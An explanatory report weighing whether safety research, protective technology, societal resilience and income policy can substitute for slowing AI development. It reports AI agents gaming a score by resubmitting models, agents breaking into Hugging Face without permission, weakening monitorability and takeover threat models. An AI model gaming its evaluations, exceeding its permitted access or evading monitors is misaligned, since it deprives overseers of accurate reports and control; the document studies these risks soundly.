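Governments may decide that the drawbacks of a pause are too great, or they may want one but fail to agree on it. Developers could still try to make their systems safer and to build protective technologies before dangerous ones. Societies could strengthen their defences against misuse and accidents, and decide in advance how people will share power and income. A fatalist expects none of these measures to change the outcome.

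Amodei thinks building and governing AI carefully could make the risk very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. But he also wants a slowdown, so he doesn't offer preparation as a replacement for one.

### How far AI could get in 18 months

If METR's trend held, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 32-fold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect, from 27 hours to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

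If the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer, the increase would be 47-fold or 23-fold. A bigger question is what such an increase means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, each doubling was about equally hard, so this difference matters less for the models of 2026. Naam found that the task lengths OpenAI measured in its own work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

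A 32-fold increase in task length means that a safeguard designed for today's models might have to work on very different ones before the law requiring it took effect. The danger would not necessarily increase 32-fold.

### Can AI do the safety research?

Safety research might keep up if AI systems did much of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small models, including deception, exploiting loopholes and agreeing with users who are wrong. Five agents worked on each fault at once, for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and then tried something else.

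The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal for every one of those faults, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods while the humans could not revise theirs. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a company could afford many agents.

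In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging because each generation of AI would have to help align a stronger one.

Researchers already knew how to measure these faults. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have no target to optimize when a fault is unknown or too rare to test for. Some faults may also appear only when a model works for days, which makes experiments on them slow. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues think alignment could improve more slowly than capability. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

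Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI to become good at alignment experiments and capabilities research at about the same time, because both need much the same skills. Deciding what to aim for and how to measure it is harder to automate, because there is no quick way to check the answers. The evidence so far supports this. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

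The part of the research that AI cannot speed up limits how fast the whole can go. If AI makes a share a of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speedup is 1/(1 − a + a/s):

| Share of alignment research that AI speeds up | Total speedup if that share goes 10 times faster | Total speedup if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
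| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Nobody has measured this share. If it is only half, alignment research can never go more than twice as fast. That would only match the doubling in the pace of AI progress that Mowshowitz reports from METR's study. On Gan's figures, a company that never slowed down would need about three times the safety progress he assumes to stay under his monthly limit on danger.

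People can try to increase the share. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes that safety researchers turn more of their problems into scored tasks, as companies already do for capabilities. Humans would still have to choose which scores are worth improving, but they would have more time to do it.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but wrong case that the next model is safe, even without any intent to deceive. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are worst at spotting.

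Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten safety checks each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that they all share a flaw that hides the danger, the chance that every check misses it is at least 5%, however many checks researchers add.

In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like this, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that an error about alignment might come to light only after a company had deployed a dangerous system. The plan they examine is meant to limit this risk by keeping each generation of AI only a little more capable than the one that checks it. Racing makes that difficult because AI keeps advancing during each check. If a check takes three months, the length of tasks that AI can do grows 1.8-fold in that time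 at today's pace, and would grow eightfold if the doubling time fell to one month.

### Building the protection first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Without a slowdown, only speeding up the protective technologies is left, but that is enough if they arrive before the dangerous ones. For example, if a new weapon is two years away and the defence against it is three years away, speeding up the defence by more than a year means it arrives first.

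Cybersecurity provided a test in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others had anything similar. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. That is a little discouraging, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. The head start may also be short, since CAISI found one Chinese model only about four months behind the American frontier in cyberattack skills. Early access therefore mainly protects software that people can repair within months.

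Preparing for biological attacks may be harder. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. He says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and recommends that regulators start setting standards for AI simulations that could replace some of the tests. Governments can move faster in an emergency, as they did when they authorised Covid vaccines in less than a year, but AI is now advancing fast enough that even a year is a long time.

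Developers can apply the same principle to AI itself. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which faults the next generation will have, so that researchers can write tests for them in advance. Cotton-Barratt would concentrate on work that won't come automatically from capabilities research, such as better measures of alignment. He admits that automating conceptual research is risky too, because it could contribute to dangerous technologies.

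It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which made models better at following instructions. But it also made chatbots far easier to sell and brought more money into the race to develop AI.

### Making society harder to hurt

Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm AI causes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and one company's success at alignment does little to protect people from a model someone else runs.

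Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may discover drugs much faster, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless somebody reforms the trials. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and criticises the tendency to treat it like a separate species. If they are right, the gorilla comparison is misleading and societies have more time to adapt than the time horizon suggests.

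This view assumes that slow institutions delay harmful uses of AI as well as useful ones. A hospital has to wait for a regulator's approval before it uses a new drug, but criminals can attack its computers at any time. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face without anyone's permission. Slow institutions therefore probably protect people more from sudden unemployment than from attacks or escaped AI systems.

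Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that runaway progress is not imminent. They asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously, so they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

By late 2026, resilience was attracting more money and attention. Woollaston (2026) reported in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to it. In early December, Hashim and colleagues reported that the US National Security Agency had called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) found in *Load-Bearing* that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they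 can safeguard against its risks. This adds new weaknesses while others are trying to repair existing ones.

Resilience works best against disasters that leave people able to recover. It could also make a permanent loss of control less likely, because an AI trying to take over would probably need to break into computers, get money and deceive people, and better security would make all three harder. It's much less clear that better security would stop a superintelligence, which might find weaknesses no human defender had thought of.

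### Deciding who benefits

Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could leave most people powerless if it obeyed only a few. In his June essay, Amodei proposes wage insurance, which would pay workers the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could pay everyone a basic income or give everyone a capital account. To limit state power, he would ban fully autonomous weapons at home, and suggests courts could have an off switch for such weapons elsewhere. People facing government action would also have a right to AI as capable as the government's.

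Paying for this may be easier than it sounds. Giving $12,000 a year to each of 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion, or roughly 13% of the US economy. If AI doubled the economy, the same payments would cost less than 7% of it. A harder problem is ensuring that whoever controls the economy keeps making the payments.

Fernando Borretti argues in *On Inevitability* that nobody can guarantee the state will keep supporting people once machines do all the work. The state would no longer need to tax people's earnings. People couldn't pressure the government by striking, and AI surveillance would stop them from rebelling. Sooner or later, officials would ask why the state was supporting people at all. Borretti dismisses talk of laws and institutions as "just shuffling the papers" and concludes that people must prevent superintelligence from being built.

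His argument assumes that governments look after people only when they need those people. Support for pensioners is weak evidence against this, because pensioners vote and have children who work. Countries that live off oil are a better test, because their governments can earn a lot from relatively few workers. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it later put much of the revenue into a public fund. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship when large-scale production began in the 1990s, and most of its people stayed poor. This suggests that institutions can influence who benefits from such wealth if they are strong before it arrives.

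Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so it can't show what would happen if AI replaced them all. In that case, a government's promises might depend on whether its AI systems would refuse an unlawful order. Amodei suggests training autonomous weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, but that requires solving at least part of the alignment problem. Borretti's argument is therefore a good reason to settle these questions while governments still depend on people, and it doesn't prove that doing so would be useless.

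### Is superintelligence beyond any preparation?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at MIRI, hold that no preparation now available is enough without a halt. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and so cannot choose what a system ends up wanting. Researchers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, but their methods have to work the first time they are used on a system strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe that engineers can't reach to repair. They don't oppose superintelligence forever, and Soares calls an aligned one "our best bet" for filling the universe with good things, in a passage that Borretti quotes.

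Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Chen and colleagues' methods also worked on larger models, but those models were far too weak to take over, so this is only slight evidence against their case. If AI becomes dangerous gradually rather than in one leap, accidents like the Hugging Face breach can warn developers while they can still correct their systems. But developers need time to learn from each accident, and they have little in a race. The argument that preparation is not enough is therefore most convincing when nobody slows down.

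Roman Yampolskiy goes further and argues that nobody can control a superintelligence. He reasons that people can't fully understand how today's AI works or predict what it will do, and that both will get harder as AI becomes more capable. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article by Tamlyn Hunt, summarises the 2022 paper in which he makes this argument.

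However, people can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps. Someone who plays against a strong chess program can't foresee its moves but can be confident it will win, because they know its goal. People might similarly trust a superintelligence if they had very good evidence about its goals. Nobody knows how to get such evidence, so Yampolskiy is right that safety can't be guaranteed, but it doesn't follow that safety is impossible.

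A superintelligence would also have to remain safe for as long as it ran. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of making a fatal mistake each day, the total risk would be about 0.4% over ten years but 31% over a thousand. The total would stay low only if the daily chance kept falling, perhaps because the AI continued to improve its own safety.

Hunt concludes that imperfect safety measures are worse than useless, because a superintelligence would exploit any gap and the measures encourage companies to keep developing AI. Yampolskiy was milder in his reply, telling Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. On that estimate, preparation could change the outcome, but refusing to build superintelligence would change it far more.

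### Does preparation need a slowdown?

Some preparation can succeed at the current pace of AI development. An engineer can upgrade a bank's encryption and a legislature can pass wage insurance without knowing how to align a superintelligence. These measures would help a lot if AI remained controllable, but little if it didn't. Alignment research matters most in the worst cases and would also benefit most from extra time.

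Safety can also get worse while people are working on it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties of frontier models that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected. Better monitors might compensate, but people would have to develop them before the next generation of models made them out of date.

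Kapoor and colleagues criticise people for relying mainly on slower AI progress, but accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They object when people use that time only to preserve existing institutions. Extra time for drug regulators, for example, would be much more useful if they spent it working out how to test drugs faster.

Preparation can also make a later slowdown possible. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If Congress gave the Commerce Secretary power to halt a dangerous model, those auditors and the external evaluators already working inside some companies might be the first outsiders to know when to use that power.
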